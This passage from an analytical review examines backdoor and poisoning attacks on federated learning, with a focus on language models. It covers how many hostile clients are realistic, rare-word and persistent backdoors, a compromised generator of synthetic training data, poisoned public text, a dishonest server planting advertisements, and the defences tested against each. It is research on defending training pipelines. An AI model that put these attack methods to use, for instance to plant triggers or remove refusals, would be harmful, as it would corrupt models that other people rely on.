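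Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that model poisoning could involve at most about 0.01 percent of clients. They allow 0.1 percent for data poisoning, because an attacker can feed a phone false data without breaking into it. They based these limits on surveys and expert discussion, not measurements of real attacks. Even 0.01 percent of Gboard phones is 100,000 devices, which would cost $2.5 million at $25 each, an amount a government could easily afford.

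### Results at realistic shares

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated three federations and tested *untargeted* poisoning, which aims to lower a model's accuracy on all inputs. The table shows the model's accuracy (%) under plain averaging.

| Task | Clients | Sampled per round | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% hostile | Model poisoning, 0.01% hostile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten characters (FEMNIST) | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
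| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The figures come from the paper's introduction, which gives FEMNIST losses of 2 points from data poisoning and 10 from model poisoning. The results section gives losses of about 5 and 2 points, respectively.

The model-poisoning column doesn't show that plain averaging withstands the attack, because it reports the best accuracy the model reached in any round. A model that reached 73 percent and collapsed in the next round would still count as 73 percent accurate. Under plain averaging, a single hostile client can send an update large enough to ruin the model as soon as the server selects that client. If hostile clients turned up at the stated rate, about nine in ten FEMNIST and CIFAR10 runs would have included at least one round with a hostile client. The measure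 is still defensible, because a server that keeps old versions of the model could go back to the good one.

The results with *norm-bounding*, a cap on the size of updates, are stronger. With up to 1 percent of clients hostile, attacks on this rule lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in most settings. In a run of 5,000 rounds with 0.1 percent hostile clients, the strongest model-poisoning attack lowered it by less than 5 points.

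None of these tests used a language model or a backdoor. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that mislabelled data can plant a backdoor even in a defended federation, but that the same method fails to cause general damage. Their accuracy figures cover only attacks meant to cause general damage, though their critique of the assumed shares applies to every kind of attack. Xiong, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Transferable Adversarial Attacks and Robust Defense in Federated Learning*, cite that critique as a reason to study crafted inputs instead of poisoning.

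### One hostile client in a thousand

Suppose that a federation has a million clients with equal amounts of data, that 1,000 of them (0.1 percent) are hostile, and that the server samples 1,000 clients per round. On average, one hostile client takes part in each round, with 0.1 percent of the weight. The chance that a round contains none is

$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

Another 37 percent of rounds contain exactly one hostile client, and 26 percent contain two or more. Hostile clients outnumbered honest ones in 18 percent of rounds in the ten-client federation described earlier, but in practice that will never happen in this one.

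Averaging dilutes an attack only if the server caps the size of updates. Without a cap, a hostile client could enlarge its update to cancel its small weight, and 63 percent of rounds contain at least one hostile client. If the server shrinks every update to the size of a typical honest one, the hostile client's share of the average falls back to about 0.1 percent.

Dilution also requires honest clients to counteract the attack. In the simple model from the previous section, the damage settles at $pa/(pa + (1-p)b)$, where $p$ is the hostile share and $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the hostile and honest pulls. With $p = 0.001$ and equal pulls, the damage is 0.1 percent. If the honest pull is a tenth as strong as the hostile one, the damage is 1 percent. If the honest pull is a thousandth as strong, the damage reaches 50 percent, and with no honest pull it eventually becomes total.

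If honest clients' updates do not counteract an attack, damage that takes 100 rounds with 20 percent hostile clients would take about 20,000 rounds with 0.1 percent. A large federation is therefore safe from attacks that honest training counteracts even weakly. Attacks it does not counteract take longer but may still succeed.

### Rare words

Yoo and Kwak (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling*, looked for parameters that honest clients leave alone. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, for every token in its vocabulary. In a text classifier, training changes a token's embedding only if that token occurs in the training text. If a trigger word is rare enough, honest clients send back a change of zero for its embedding. With $m$ clients in the round, one of them hostile, and a hostile change of $\delta$, the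 embedding $e$ becomes

$$e_{t+1} = e_t + \frac{1}{m}(\delta + 0 + \dots + 0) = e_t + \frac{\delta}{m}.$$

Averaging makes the change smaller, but no later honest update reverses it, so the next hostile client can add to it.

The experiments used DistilBERT, a small language model, in a federation of 100 clients with ten sampled per round. On SST-2, a set of sentences to classify as positive or negative, the backdoor worked more than 90 percent of the time when 0.1 percent of clients were hostile. On a harder task with 20 news topics, 0.3 percent was enough for what Yoo and Kwak call adequate performance.

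Yoo and Kwak simulated a hostile share of 0.1 percent among 100 clients, or a tenth of a client, by letting one hostile client take part about once every 100 rounds. The SST-2 run lasted 200 rounds, so the client took part about twice, each time with a tenth of the weight. In the million-client example, a hostile client has a thousandth of the weight.

The server in these experiments also used *momentum*, which repeats 90 percent of each change in the next round, 81 percent in the one after, and so on. Over many rounds, the total approaches ten times the original change. Averaging over ten clients had cut the hostile change to a tenth of its size, so momentum would have restored it to full size. With 1,000 clients per round, the same momentum would bring it to only a hundredth of full size.

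Attackers could make up for this by persisting over many rounds. If the hostile clients in the million-client example all push the embedding of one rare, otherwise unused word towards the same value, they close about 0.1 percent of the remaining distance per round even without momentum, and get halfway in about 700 rounds. But 1,000 honest clients write far more text than nine, and some may use the rare word. Yoo and Kwak acknowledge that real federations may have more than 10,000 participants and a much smaller hostile share than they tested.

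The attack may also transfer poorly to current language models. Yoo and Kwak trained BART, a model that generates text, to produce a chosen headline. With 3 and 5 percent of clients hostile, the output matched the headline exactly in 63 and 85 percent of cases, respectively. LoRA fine-tuning normally freezes the embeddings, so a client that uploads only an adapter cannot change them. The adapter's own parameters are used on every input, so an attacker has fewer parameters to alter that honest training leaves unchanged.

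Norm-bounding barely hindered the attack, because a change to a few embeddings is small compared with a whole update. Taking the median of the clients' values for each parameter stopped it, because most clients report no change to those embeddings.

### Backdoors that outlast the attacker

An attacker who only occasionally takes part needs a backdoor that survives the honest rounds in between. *SDBA* (Choe, Park and colleagues, 2024) measured this survival on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) in a federation of 8,000 clients. For 30 rounds, one of the ten clients sampled in each round was hostile, and then the attack stopped.

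With the simplest attack, the backdoor kept working on more than half of the test inputs for 355 rounds after the attack began. Neurotoxin, an earlier method that changes only parameters that honest clients rarely alter, extended this to 391 rounds. Choe and colleagues' own method, which confines the attack to one type of layer, extended it to 565. The backdoors lasted at least 325, 361 and 535 rounds after the attacker left.

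Model size may affect how long a backdoor lasts. In an older type of network with 10 million parameters, the simplest backdoor had almost disappeared after 36 rounds. Choe and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 has so many parameters that updates from honest clients don't overwrite the backdoor. They also found that avoiding frequently changed parameters within the chosen layer made the GPT-2 backdoor less durable, so rare updates to the backdoor's parameters cannot fully explain its durability.

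Other recent studies found similar results. In *BackFed* (2025), a benchmark for backdoors in federated learning, hostile clients made up 10 percent of the federation and enlarged their updates. The attack success rate on two small language models stayed above 95 percent for the 200 rounds after the attack ended. *STAIN-FL* (Kaur, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoning in only some rounds can leave a longer-lasting backdoor than poisoning in all of them. In one setting, the success rate took 250 rounds to settle below 25 percent after intermittent poisoning, compared with 53 after continuous poisoning. However, that federation had four clients and analysed surveillance video.

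*Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (2026) reports a test on a more modern 7-billion-parameter language model, though without federated learning. A backdoor still worked 16 percent of the time after the main stage of honest training, and 800 further updates on the same honest data did not reduce that rate.

These studies are better evidence that an attack's effects last than that a small share of hostile clients can cause them. Choe and colleagues' federation had 8,000 clients, but the attacker supplied a tenth of the updates in every average during the attack. To supply that share under random sampling, the attacker would need to control about 800 clients.

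Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, offer a way to weigh durability against the hostile share. In their model, an owner hands each training step to one outside trainer, chosen at random, and trainers are hostile with probability $p$. A working backdoor survives $\pi$ honest steps in a row but not $\pi + 1$. In the attacker's best case, where honest steps never undo a half-finished backdoor, their equations reduce to

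$$P(\text{backdoor works}) = 1 - (1-p)^{\pi+1},$$

which is the chance that at least one of the last $\pi + 1$ steps was hostile. Seddik and colleagues estimated $\pi = 27$ for an image classifier. With 10 percent hostile trainers, the backdoor would work 95 percent of the time, and with 0.1 percent only 3 percent of the time. But if the backdoor survived 325 steps, as the simplest one in GPT-2 survived at least 325 rounds, the 3 percent would become 28 percent.

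This illustration is probably too favourable to the attacker. Its trainers take turns, so a hostile step has full weight, whereas in the million-client example it has a thousandth of the weight. Still, a defender who relies on the hostile share being small also needs backdoors to fade quickly, and in language models they may not.

### Share or number

The dilution argument holds only if an attack's effect depends on the proportion of training that is hostile. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) presents evidence against this. In centralised pretraining, 250 poisoned documents had a similar effect on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. At about 1,000 tokens each, the 250 documents would make up roughly a millionth of the largest dataset.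 The researchers found the same pattern in fine-tuning.

Centralised training also averages, because it computes each step from a batch of examples. If every client in a federation took a single step on its own batch, FedAvg would give the same result as one step on all the batches together. The finding therefore casts doubt on dilution as a defence. In the million-client example, one poisoned text from each hostile client would add up to 1,000, four times the number that sufficed in pretraining. But clients normally take many steps before averaging, and a server may cap their updates, so the finding may not apply to federated training.

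The most direct evidence from federated language models favours dilution. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* reports tests in which ten clients fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter models using LoRA, with a tenth of each affected client's examples poisoned. With one affected client, the attack success rate stayed below 1 percent after 100 rounds, and with four it exceeded 60 percent. If hostile changes accumulated, one client over 100 rounds should have had about the same effect as four clients over 25. The attack with one client may have failed because even four clients would have needed more than 25 rounds, or because the nine unaffected clients kept pulling the shared adapter away from the backdoor.

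A single client in ten can therefore be too weak to plant a backdoor. This is consistent with the attacks in the previous section, where hostile clients trained entirely on harmful data and aimed to change the model's general behaviour. *FedGraph* (2026) describes the effect of backdoors on federated fine-tuning as underexplored.

### Who trains language models this way

The clearest large-scale case is Gboard. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how Google trains the app's language models on users' phones. These models do far less than a general chatbot, helping with tasks such as predicting the next word, completing sentences and proofreading (Xu and Zhang, 2024, *Advances in private training for production on-device language models*). Federated learning is on by default, according to Google's help page *Learn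 how Gboard gets better*. With about a billion installations, Gboard is the kind of federation that Shejwalkar and colleagues had in mind.

It also has a form of the cap on each participant's influence that dilution requires. Differential privacy limits how much any one participant can affect the model, normally by capping each contribution and adding noise. Google's earlier system also limited how often a phone could contribute, for example to once in 144 hours.

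Google has since changed the system in a way that removes one type of attack. Daly, Xiao and colleagues explain in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) that phones now upload encrypted training data instead of updates. A published program then computes the gradients on Google's servers, inside protected hardware that keeps the operator from reading the data. A hostile phone therefore has no update to manipulate, but it can still upload false text. That attack is easier, and Shejwalkar and colleagues allow ten times as many hostile clients for it. Whether the new system still counts as federated learning depends on the definition, which Google revised in 2024 to focus on privacy principles instead of where the computation happens. Phone hardware also no longer limits model size, so Google could use the system for larger language models.

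Daly and colleagues mention federations of organisations, such as hospitals that train together on medical records and banks that train fraud detectors. If such a federation has ten members, one hostile member makes up 10 percent of it, so a hostile share of 0.1 percent is impossible. The usual experiments, with 10 to 15 clients, are a realistic size for this setting, but their hostile shares of 20 to 40 percent are harder to defend. In a federation of ten, two to four organisations would have to collude or be compromised by the same intruder.

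For such federations, Shejwalkar and colleagues rely more on institutional safeguards than on dilution by averaging. They argue that manipulated updates are unlikely because banks and hospitals sign contracts, maintain their software professionally and would face criminal liability for hacking. In this setting they tested only poisoned data from a small share of the organisations' users, not manipulated updates. The poisoned data had negligible effects even under plain averaging. Their argument is reasonable for a deliberate conspiracy but weaker for a single dishonest employee or an intruder who controls one member's training for a few days. They consider brief intrusions less of a threat because an attack on updates has to persist, but in the test by Li and colleagues, hostile clients that left early did lasting damage.

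### An experiment that could settle it

The dispute over large federations is about whether hostile training loses its effect when honest clients vastly outnumber hostile ones. A direct test would hold the number of hostile clients at 1,000 and increase the total from 10,000 to a million, which lowers the hostile share from 10 percent to 0.1 percent. The server would sample 1,000 clients per round, cap the size of their updates, and continue until every client had taken part once, which takes 10 rounds in the smallest federation and 1,000 in the largest. The hostile clients would contribute the same total weight in both, but the largest would include far more honest updates. The attack's success rate should fall as the federation grows if it depends on the hostile share, and should hardly change if it depends on the number of hostile contributions.

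The test should use a current language model with LoRA adapters and cover both a backdoor and the removal of refusals. Training on honest clients' data probably counteracts these attacks to different degrees, so one could fade while the other persists. The test of refusal removal should be run with and without refusals in the honest data, since their presence may determine how strongly honest training counteracts the attack.

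Compute is the main obstacle. With 50 local steps per client, the largest run would need 50 million training steps, whereas a 20-round run with 15 clients, like those of Li and colleagues, needs 15,000. Using a small language model and five local steps per client would take far less compute and still test whether size alone protects a federation.

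## The view that the weakness comes from the base model, the data or the server

Other researchers think that a federation of entirely honest clients can still produce a backdoored model, so the number of hostile clients, which both views so far use, is the wrong measure of the danger. The backdoor may come from the base model the server started with, from text that honest clients collected without checking it, or from the server itself. In all of these cases, a defence that searches for hostile clients would find none.

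Each of these routes has worked in simulations, but none of the experiments measures how often real attackers use them. The evidence that defenders overlook these routes is therefore stronger than the evidence that the routes are the main ones.

### Synthetic data from a compromised helper

A server has no access to its clients' data, so it may lack suitable data for training a starting model. A large commercial model can generate synthetic examples to fill this gap. Li, Wu and Wang (2024), in *Foundation Models in Federated Learning*, showed how this can give every client a backdoor. They call the large model a *foundation model*, the usual term for a model trained on broad data that others adapt to many tasks. Here it produces training data (GPT-4 for text and Dall-E for images) rather than serving as the federation's base model. The clients train much smaller models, using DistilBERT to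 sort news articles by topic and ResNet-18 to classify photographs.

The backdoor reaches the clients in five steps:

1. The attacker slips a hidden instruction into the server's requests to the helper. This does not change the helper's weights, because large models will follow a pattern from a few examples in their input.
2. The helper writes 10,000 training examples. In every category except the one the attacker has chosen, a fifth of the examples contain the trigger and carry the chosen category as a false label.
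3. The server trains the starting model on these examples. The model learns the backdoor along with the task, and the server sends it to every client.
4. The clients train on their own clean data and return the results. This weakens the backdoor somewhat.
5. The server averages the results and then trains the averaged model on the synthetic examples again, a procedure called *knowledge distillation*. This lets the clients' models share what they have learned.

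The last step matters most. If $G$ is the averaged model, $\bar g$ the mean prediction of the clients' models, and $y$ the label of a synthetic example $x$, the server minimises

$$0.2\,\mathrm{CE}\big(G(x), y\big) + 0.8\,\mathrm{KL}\big(G(x), \bar g(x)\big).$$

The first term (cross-entropy) penalises $G$ for departing from the label, and the second (Kullback–Leibler divergence) for departing from the clients' mean prediction. On a poisoned example, both terms push $G$ towards the attacker's category, because the label is deliberately false and the clients' models, which all started with the backdoor, tend to predict the same category. Each round of distillation therefore restores some of the backdoor behaviour that honest training removed.

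In *Backdoor Threats from Compromised Foundation Models to Federated Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) had tried a simpler version without distillation, in which the poisoned examples affect only the starting model. The table compares their attack success rates (in percent) on news articles (AG-News) with the later rates on photographs (CIFAR-10). All rates are for data divided evenly among the clients.

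| Task | Clients | No attack | Attack by a client | Attack through the helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 100 | 3.87 | 3.96 | 96.36 |
| Photographs | 10 | 1.96 | 40.58 | 93.83 |
| News articles | 100 | 1.15 | 7.53 | 93.76 |
| News articles | 10 | 0.73 | 98.92 | 95.57 |

The attack by a single client barely worked when there were 100 clients. The server sampled 10 clients per round for photographs and 15 for news, so a hostile client would have missed most rounds and had little weight in the others. Enlarging the hostile update by 300 percent did not make up for this in the photograph experiments. The helper's examples reached every client before the first round, and the number of clients made little difference to their effect.

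The comparison is uneven, though, because one attacker controls a single client while the other controls a fifth of most categories in a dataset that shapes every client's starting model. With ten clients and news articles, the hostile client did slightly better than the helper. Other results for small federations also vary. Li, Wu and Wang report success rates of 71 to 79 percent for the helper attack on news articles with ten clients. *Unveiling Backdoor Risks Brought by Foundation Models in Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (Li, Wu and Wang, 2023) tests clients with different model designs and unevenly distributed data. On news articles with 50 clients, the helper attack succeeded 72 percent of the time and the client attack 0.3 percent. With five clients, the rates were 20 percent for the helper attack and 42 percent for the client attack. The helper attack is most useful in large federations,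 where dilution would otherwise offer the best protection.

Defences that look for odd updates did little to stop the attack. In the ten-client news experiment with evenly divided data, Li, Wu and Wang measured an attack success rate of 76 percent without a defence, 75 percent with the combining rule Krum, and 71 percent with a cap on update size. The clients' updates came from clean data, so there was nothing suspicious to discard. Adding noise lowered the rate to 40 percent but reduced accuracy by 11.5 points. Removing neurons that clean data rarely activate lowered it to 38 percent with almost no loss of accuracy, but when clients held different kinds of articles, the rate fell only from 71 to 66 percent.

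### How long a backdoor in the starting model lasts

The backdoor in the photograph classifier depended on poisoned examples in the distillation step. When Li, Wu and Wang used poisoned examples for the starting model but clean ones for distillation, the success rate in the ten-client federation gradually fell to 10 percent. They call the attack "one-time" because the attacker acts only once, but the server reuses the poisoned examples in every round.

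By contrast, the news classifier's backdoor in the 2023 experiment still worked 95.57 percent of the time after 50 rounds with ten honest clients and no distillation. If a local iteration means one pass over a client's data, the news clients made 150 passes and the photograph clients 250, a difference that seems too small to explain the different results. The news clients also used a much lower learning rate, which may matter more. A backdoor in the starting model can evidently survive honest federated training, but it does not always.

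Neither experiment fine-tuned a large language model. Federations that do usually use LoRA, which freezes the base weights, so a backdoor in those weights may survive more easily. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) uses a single-model design that could test this. The attacker plants the backdoor before the model's release, either with poisoned data or by editing weights. An honest user then fine-tunes the model on clean data for the same task, followed by programming and mathematics problems. A federation of honest clients could take the user's place. This test would not cover weaknesses that nobody planted, such as adversarial prompts that work against both the base model and models derived from it.

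### Poisoned text in honest hands

An attacker who cannot reach the base model or the helper can still publish text and wait for someone to train on it. In *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective*, Zhao, Hu and Liu (2026) assume that the server and all the clients are honest but that some of the training text is poisoned. Clients might buy such text, collect it from users, or take it from public datasets. The paper's examples of unverified data include WildChat, which Ye and colleagues gave to the honest clients in their experiments.

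Zhao, Hu and Liu trained LoRA adapters of rank 4 on Llama-2-7B and Vicuna-7B, a chatbot derived from an earlier Llama model. Ten clients took part in 100 rounds of training on general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA or SimpleQuestions. Each poisoned example had a trigger in the question, either a common English word or a meaningless string of letters, and the attacker's text in the answer.

When 10 percent of each client's examples were poisoned, the backdoor worked between 92.8 and 99.5 percent of the time, depending on the model, dataset and trigger. The common word was about as effective a trigger as the meaningless string, so a search for strange text could miss a working trigger. With 2 percent of examples poisoned, the success rate still exceeded 70 percent, and it levelled off near 95 percent once the poisoned share reached 6 percent. Accuracy on ordinary questions fell only slightly.

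The outcome changed when only some clients had poisoned text. As the previous section described, the success rate was below 1 percent with one affected client in ten and above 60 percent with four. These runs also contained less poison overall. A tenth of each affected client's examples were poisoned, or 1 percent of all examples with one affected client and 4 percent with four. Even so, poisoning 2 percent of the examples, spread evenly over ten clients, worked at least as well as poisoning 4 percent concentrated in four, so the distribution of the poison seems to matter as well as the amount.

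These results fit both earlier views. The global model took on a fault from its clients' data, as the inheritance view predicts, but it stayed free of the fault when nine clean clients outweighed one affected client, as the dilution view predicts. Dilution depends on new clients having clean data, though. If all clients draw on the same contaminated source, averaging over more of them does not lower the poisoned share.

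Poisoning public data may also be cheap. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that it costs no more than $100, which is far less than breaking into thousands of phones would cost. However, $100 would not pay to poison 2 percent of a very large dataset.

### The backdoor signal-to-noise ratio

Zhao and colleagues explain the effect of spreading a backdoor across many clients by treating it as a weak signal that those clients send at once. Honest clients have different data, so their updates move the model in different directions, and averaging cancels much of that movement. Clients with the same poisoned pattern send updates that partly point in the same direction, and averaging preserves the part they share.

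To measure it, they compare the mean update of the affected clients, $\bar\Delta_{\text{aff}}$, with the mean update of the clean ones, $\bar\Delta_{\text{clean}}$. The difference gives an estimate of the direction in which the poison pushes:

$$\hat v = \frac{\bar\Delta_{\text{aff}} - \bar\Delta_{\text{clean}}}{\lVert \bar\Delta_{\text{aff}} - \bar\Delta_{\text{clean}} \rVert}.$$

They then split the averaged update $\Delta_{\text{global}}$ into the part that lies along $\hat v$, written $P\Delta_{\text{global}}$, and the part at right angles to it. The *backdoor signal-to-noise ratio* (BSNR) is the squared length of the first part divided by the squared length of the second:

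$$\text{BSNR} = \frac{\lVert P\Delta_{\text{global}} \rVert^2}{\lVert \Delta_{\text{global}} - P\Delta_{\text{global}} \rVert^2}.$$

If the two parts have lengths 3 and 4, the ratio is 9/16, or about 0.56. "Noise" is an odd name for the second part, which is mostly the learning the clients want.

The ratio rises, peaks and decays during training. At first the model has not learned to give the attacker's answer, so the poisoned examples produce large errors and the affected clients all send large updates in the same direction. The ratio peaks when the model is learning the backdoor fastest. Once the model has learned it, the poisoned examples produce almost no error, and the affected clients' updates look much like the other clients'. The ratio falls because the attack has succeeded, not because the backdoor is fading. A server that began checking updates late in training would probably find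 little evidence of the attack.

Measurements over 100 rounds showed this pattern of a quick rise and a long decay. The peak came earlier when more clients were affected. Its height rose roughly linearly with the number of affected clients until half were affected, and then fell.

The straight line does not follow from the definition. If a share $\rho$ of equally weighted clients is affected, and $d$ is the length of the difference between the two mean updates, then

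$$\Delta_{\text{global}} = \bar\Delta_{\text{clean}} + \rho\, d\, \hat v .$$

Suppose for simplicity that the clean clients' mean update has no component along $\hat v$. The ratio is then

$$\text{BSNR} = \frac{\rho^2 d^2}{\lVert \bar\Delta_{\text{clean}} \rVert^2},$$

which grows with the square of $\rho$ if nothing else changes. Going from one affected client in ten to four should multiply it by 16, not by 4. The gap $d$ probably shrinks as more clients are affected, perhaps because the global model learns the backdoor sooner and the two groups never drift as far apart.

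Zhao and colleagues think the ratio falls beyond one half because of how it is measured. With few clean clients left, their mean update becomes an unreliable baseline. This is plausible, since the attack itself does not get weaker, but it makes the ratio less useful as a measure of danger. The ratio cannot even be computed when every client has poisoned data, which is when the attack worked best, because there is no clean group to compare with. The server also could not use the ratio to detect an attack, since computing it requires knowing which clients are affected.

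### Defences when the clients are honest

Zhao and colleagues tested three defences. Krum, which favours updates that resemble their neighbours, and FreqFed, which sorts updates by their frequency patterns, kept the attack's success rate close to zero as long as fewer than half of the clients were affected. They lowered ordinary accuracy by 1 to 2 percent on average, and both failed when more than half were affected. With FoundationFL, which adds synthetic updates before combining them, the success rate rose even when affected clients were a minority.

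The paper's abstract calls existing defences "fundamentally ineffective" against this threat, which is too strong for two defences that worked until half the clients were affected. The description is more accurate when every client has poisoned data. The follow-up study *ProtegoFed* tested this case by dividing question-answering data among 25 clients and poisoning a tenth of each client's examples. Across four datasets and four kinds of trigger, Krum left the attack's success rate above 70 percent in 13 of 16 tests. This is unsurprising, because any client update Krum selects comes from a client with poisoned data.

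The one exception was on a single dataset, when the trigger was a style of writing instead of a word or sentence. Five robust combining rules, including Krum and FreqFed, cut the attack's success rate there from 99 percent to between 8 and 20 percent. Most of them hardly helped against the same trigger on the other three datasets, and it is not clear why.

### A dishonest server

Robust combining rules also depend on the server applying them honestly. In *When the Aggregator Cheats*, Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2026) asked whether a dishonest server could plant advertisements in a federated question-answering model without seeing any client's data. For example, the backdoored model might recommend a particular clinic when a patient asks for one, and otherwise behave normally.

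The server could train the finished model on advertisements just before releasing it, so no later honest training would weaken the backdoor. It is hard to do this without making the model noticeably worse. Zhu and colleagues first compared three sources of training text for the attack, using Llama-3.1-8B and medical questions. Another language model graded the answers out of 10.

| Text used to plant the backdoor | Attack success rate (%) | Quality of ordinary answers |
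|---|---|---|
| None (no attack) | – | 7.69 |
| Invented by another language model | 93 | 4.67 |
| A different public medical dataset | 32 | 5.75 |
| The clients' own data | 95 | 7.47 |

Only the clients' own data gave a backdoor that was both reliable and hard to notice. The server does not have these data, but it can recover many of the more important words in the training text from the clients' updates. Zhu and colleagues had another language model write plausible questions and answers around these words. Text that resembled the clients' records was enough, so they did not need to reconstruct the actual records.

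With every weight trainable, the attack on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded 95 to 100 percent of the time across four datasets: two medical, one on mental health and one on law. With LoRA adapters of rank 1,024, it succeeded 88 to 100 percent of the time. Results on Qwen3-8B were less consistent, at 75 to 100 percent. The paper's summary of "nearly 100%" fits Llama better than Qwen, although in most cases real client data did no better on Qwen. Recovering words from 5 percent of the updates was often enough.

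Smaller adapters made the attack harder. At rank 512, the success rate on Llama fell to 75 percent for medical questions and 72 percent for mental health, while Qwen stayed above 90 percent. A lower-rank adapter reveals less about the training text and has less room to store a backdoor. Zhu and colleagues concentrated on high ranks because adapters of rank 256 or less were hard to train in their set-up. That explanation is hard to reconcile with the experiments of Ye and colleagues at rank 32 and Zhao and colleagues at rank 4. Many federations would choose ranks like these, so the main results may overstate the danger to them.

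Further training by the clients removed most of the backdoor. Each client-side step used five question-and-answer pairs, and the backdoor's success rate fell from 95 percent to 80 after 20 steps, 42 after 40, and 8 after 100. Those 100 steps used only 500 examples, whereas the backdoors that Choe and colleagues planted in GPT-2 survived hundreds of rounds. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the trigger, which was an ordinary request and not a rare word, so the clients' normal data could gradually change the model's response to it. The backdoor would remain for clients that use the final model without further training.

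Privacy protections were less useful. Under secure aggregation, the combined update still revealed enough typical words for the attack to succeed 98 to 100 percent of the time. In another test, clients added as much noise to their updates as training could tolerate. The backdoor still worked at least 95 percent of the time, and the quality of ordinary answers fell below 4 out of 10 even without an attack. Comparing each model with its predecessor was simpler and more promising, because the poisoned model differed by 2.4 to 2.9 times the usual amount. A server that knew about this check could try to keep the change smaller.

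Zhu and colleagues concede that a dishonest server often has easier options. It could edit the model's parameters directly or, if it also runs the finished service, add hidden instructions to users' prompts. The high success rates therefore add little to what was already obvious about a server's power. The more useful finding is that keeping the raw data private did little to restrain the server. On the medical dataset in the table, reconstructed text gave a success rate of 95 percent and a quality score of 7.41, almost the same as the results from the clients' real data.

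### What federation adds to the risk

A company that pools all its data in one place faces similar problems. It may start from someone else's base model, collect text from strangers, and have to trust whoever runs the training. A dishonest operator would already have the raw data, so it would not need to reconstruct it. The success of these attacks in a federation is therefore not evidence that federation created the weaknesses they exploit.

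Poisoned text is dangerous with or without federation. Besides its pretraining experiments, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* describes fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, without federation, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, also without federation.

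It is harder to say whether federation makes poisoned text more or less potent, because Zhao and colleagues did not report a run on pooled data with the same poisoned examples, which would isolate the effect of averaging. In the centralised pretraining experiments, the model needed more poisoned examples to learn the backdoor when they were packed more densely into each batch. The researchers suggest that the number of successive training steps containing poison matters, not just the total amount. Putting all the poison in one client's dataset concentrates it in a similar way, because the other nine clients train without it. Federation might therefore offer some protection against a single bad source but almost none against a source that every client uses.

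Federation makes the data harder to inspect. With pooled data, an engineer who discovers a trigger can search for it, delete the affected examples and train again. In a federation, every client has to do its own search. Automatic filters also work less well, because each client has fewer examples from which to learn what normal data look like. *ProtegoFed* measures this with GraCeFul, a filter designed for pooled data that groups examples by the gradients they produce. When ten clients each ran it alone on one dataset, it caught between 47 and 79 percent of the poisoned examples, and the backdoor still worked between 22 and 92 percent of the time. But on another dataset, divided among 25 clients, GraCeFul still caught every poisoned example.

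Clients can share summaries of their data to recover much of what they lose. *ProtegoFed* proposes a method in which each client groups its examples and sends the server only the centre of its largest group, a list of numbers that corresponds to no real example. The server uses these centres to work out what clean data look like across the federation and sends back a common reference point, which the clients use to sort their examples again. The method caught 92 to 100 percent of the poisoned examples in the 16 main tests and reduced the attack success rate to zero in all of them. It runs before training and took about 13 seconds. On data with no poison, it lowered accuracy by less than one point.

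The shared reference helped most when some clients' datasets were mainly poison. Such a client, working alone, mistakes the poisoned examples for the normal ones. In that setting, the filter caught about half of the poisoned examples without the reference and nearly all of them with it. But the method assumes that every client runs the filter honestly, and it fails if most of the data at every client are poisoned. The loss of inspection is a real drawback of federation, but it may be a modest one for honest organisations that are willing to cooperate.

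Model poisoning by clients is the clearest risk that federation adds. A client can manipulate the update it sends, whereas someone who contributes text to a pooled dataset can affect the model only through the operator's training. Searching for hostile clients makes most sense against this risk.

Google's new system for Gboard rules out manipulated updates but not poisoned text, which shows that the risks can be separated. Google's staff cannot read the text to check it, but the program inside the protected hardware could in principle filter the text from all the phones together. This would allow some of the inspection that federation prevents.

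## Whether an input that fools one client's copy fools the others

The attacks described so far change the model during training. A client can instead send only honest updates and later search its own copy for an input that makes the model err. No check on updates would catch this attack, but the input will fool the other clients' copies only if they have inherited the same weakness.

With plain FedAvg, every client ends up with the same global model, so an input that fools one copy fools them all. The outcome is uncertain only when the copies differ, which can happen if clients hold versions from different rounds, train the finished model further on their own data, or use personalised federated learning, which gives each client its own variant of the shared model.

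### What a client can compute from its own copy

The usual way to craft an adversarial example requires the model's weights. In *projected gradient descent* (PGD), the attacker computes how each part of the input affects the model's error, nudges the input in the direction that increases the error, and repeats:

$$x_{j+1} = \Pi\big(x_j + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\, \ell(w; x_j, y)\big).$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $w$ the weights, $y$ the correct answer and $\alpha$ the step size. $\Pi$ keeps the total change within a fixed limit, so that a person would not notice it. A client already has $w$, while an outsider has to train a substitute model and hope that an input that fools it also fools the real one. Kim, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Internal Evasion Attacks in Federated Learning*, give the example of a client that helps to train a spam filter and then uses its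 copy to write messages that get past the other members' filters.

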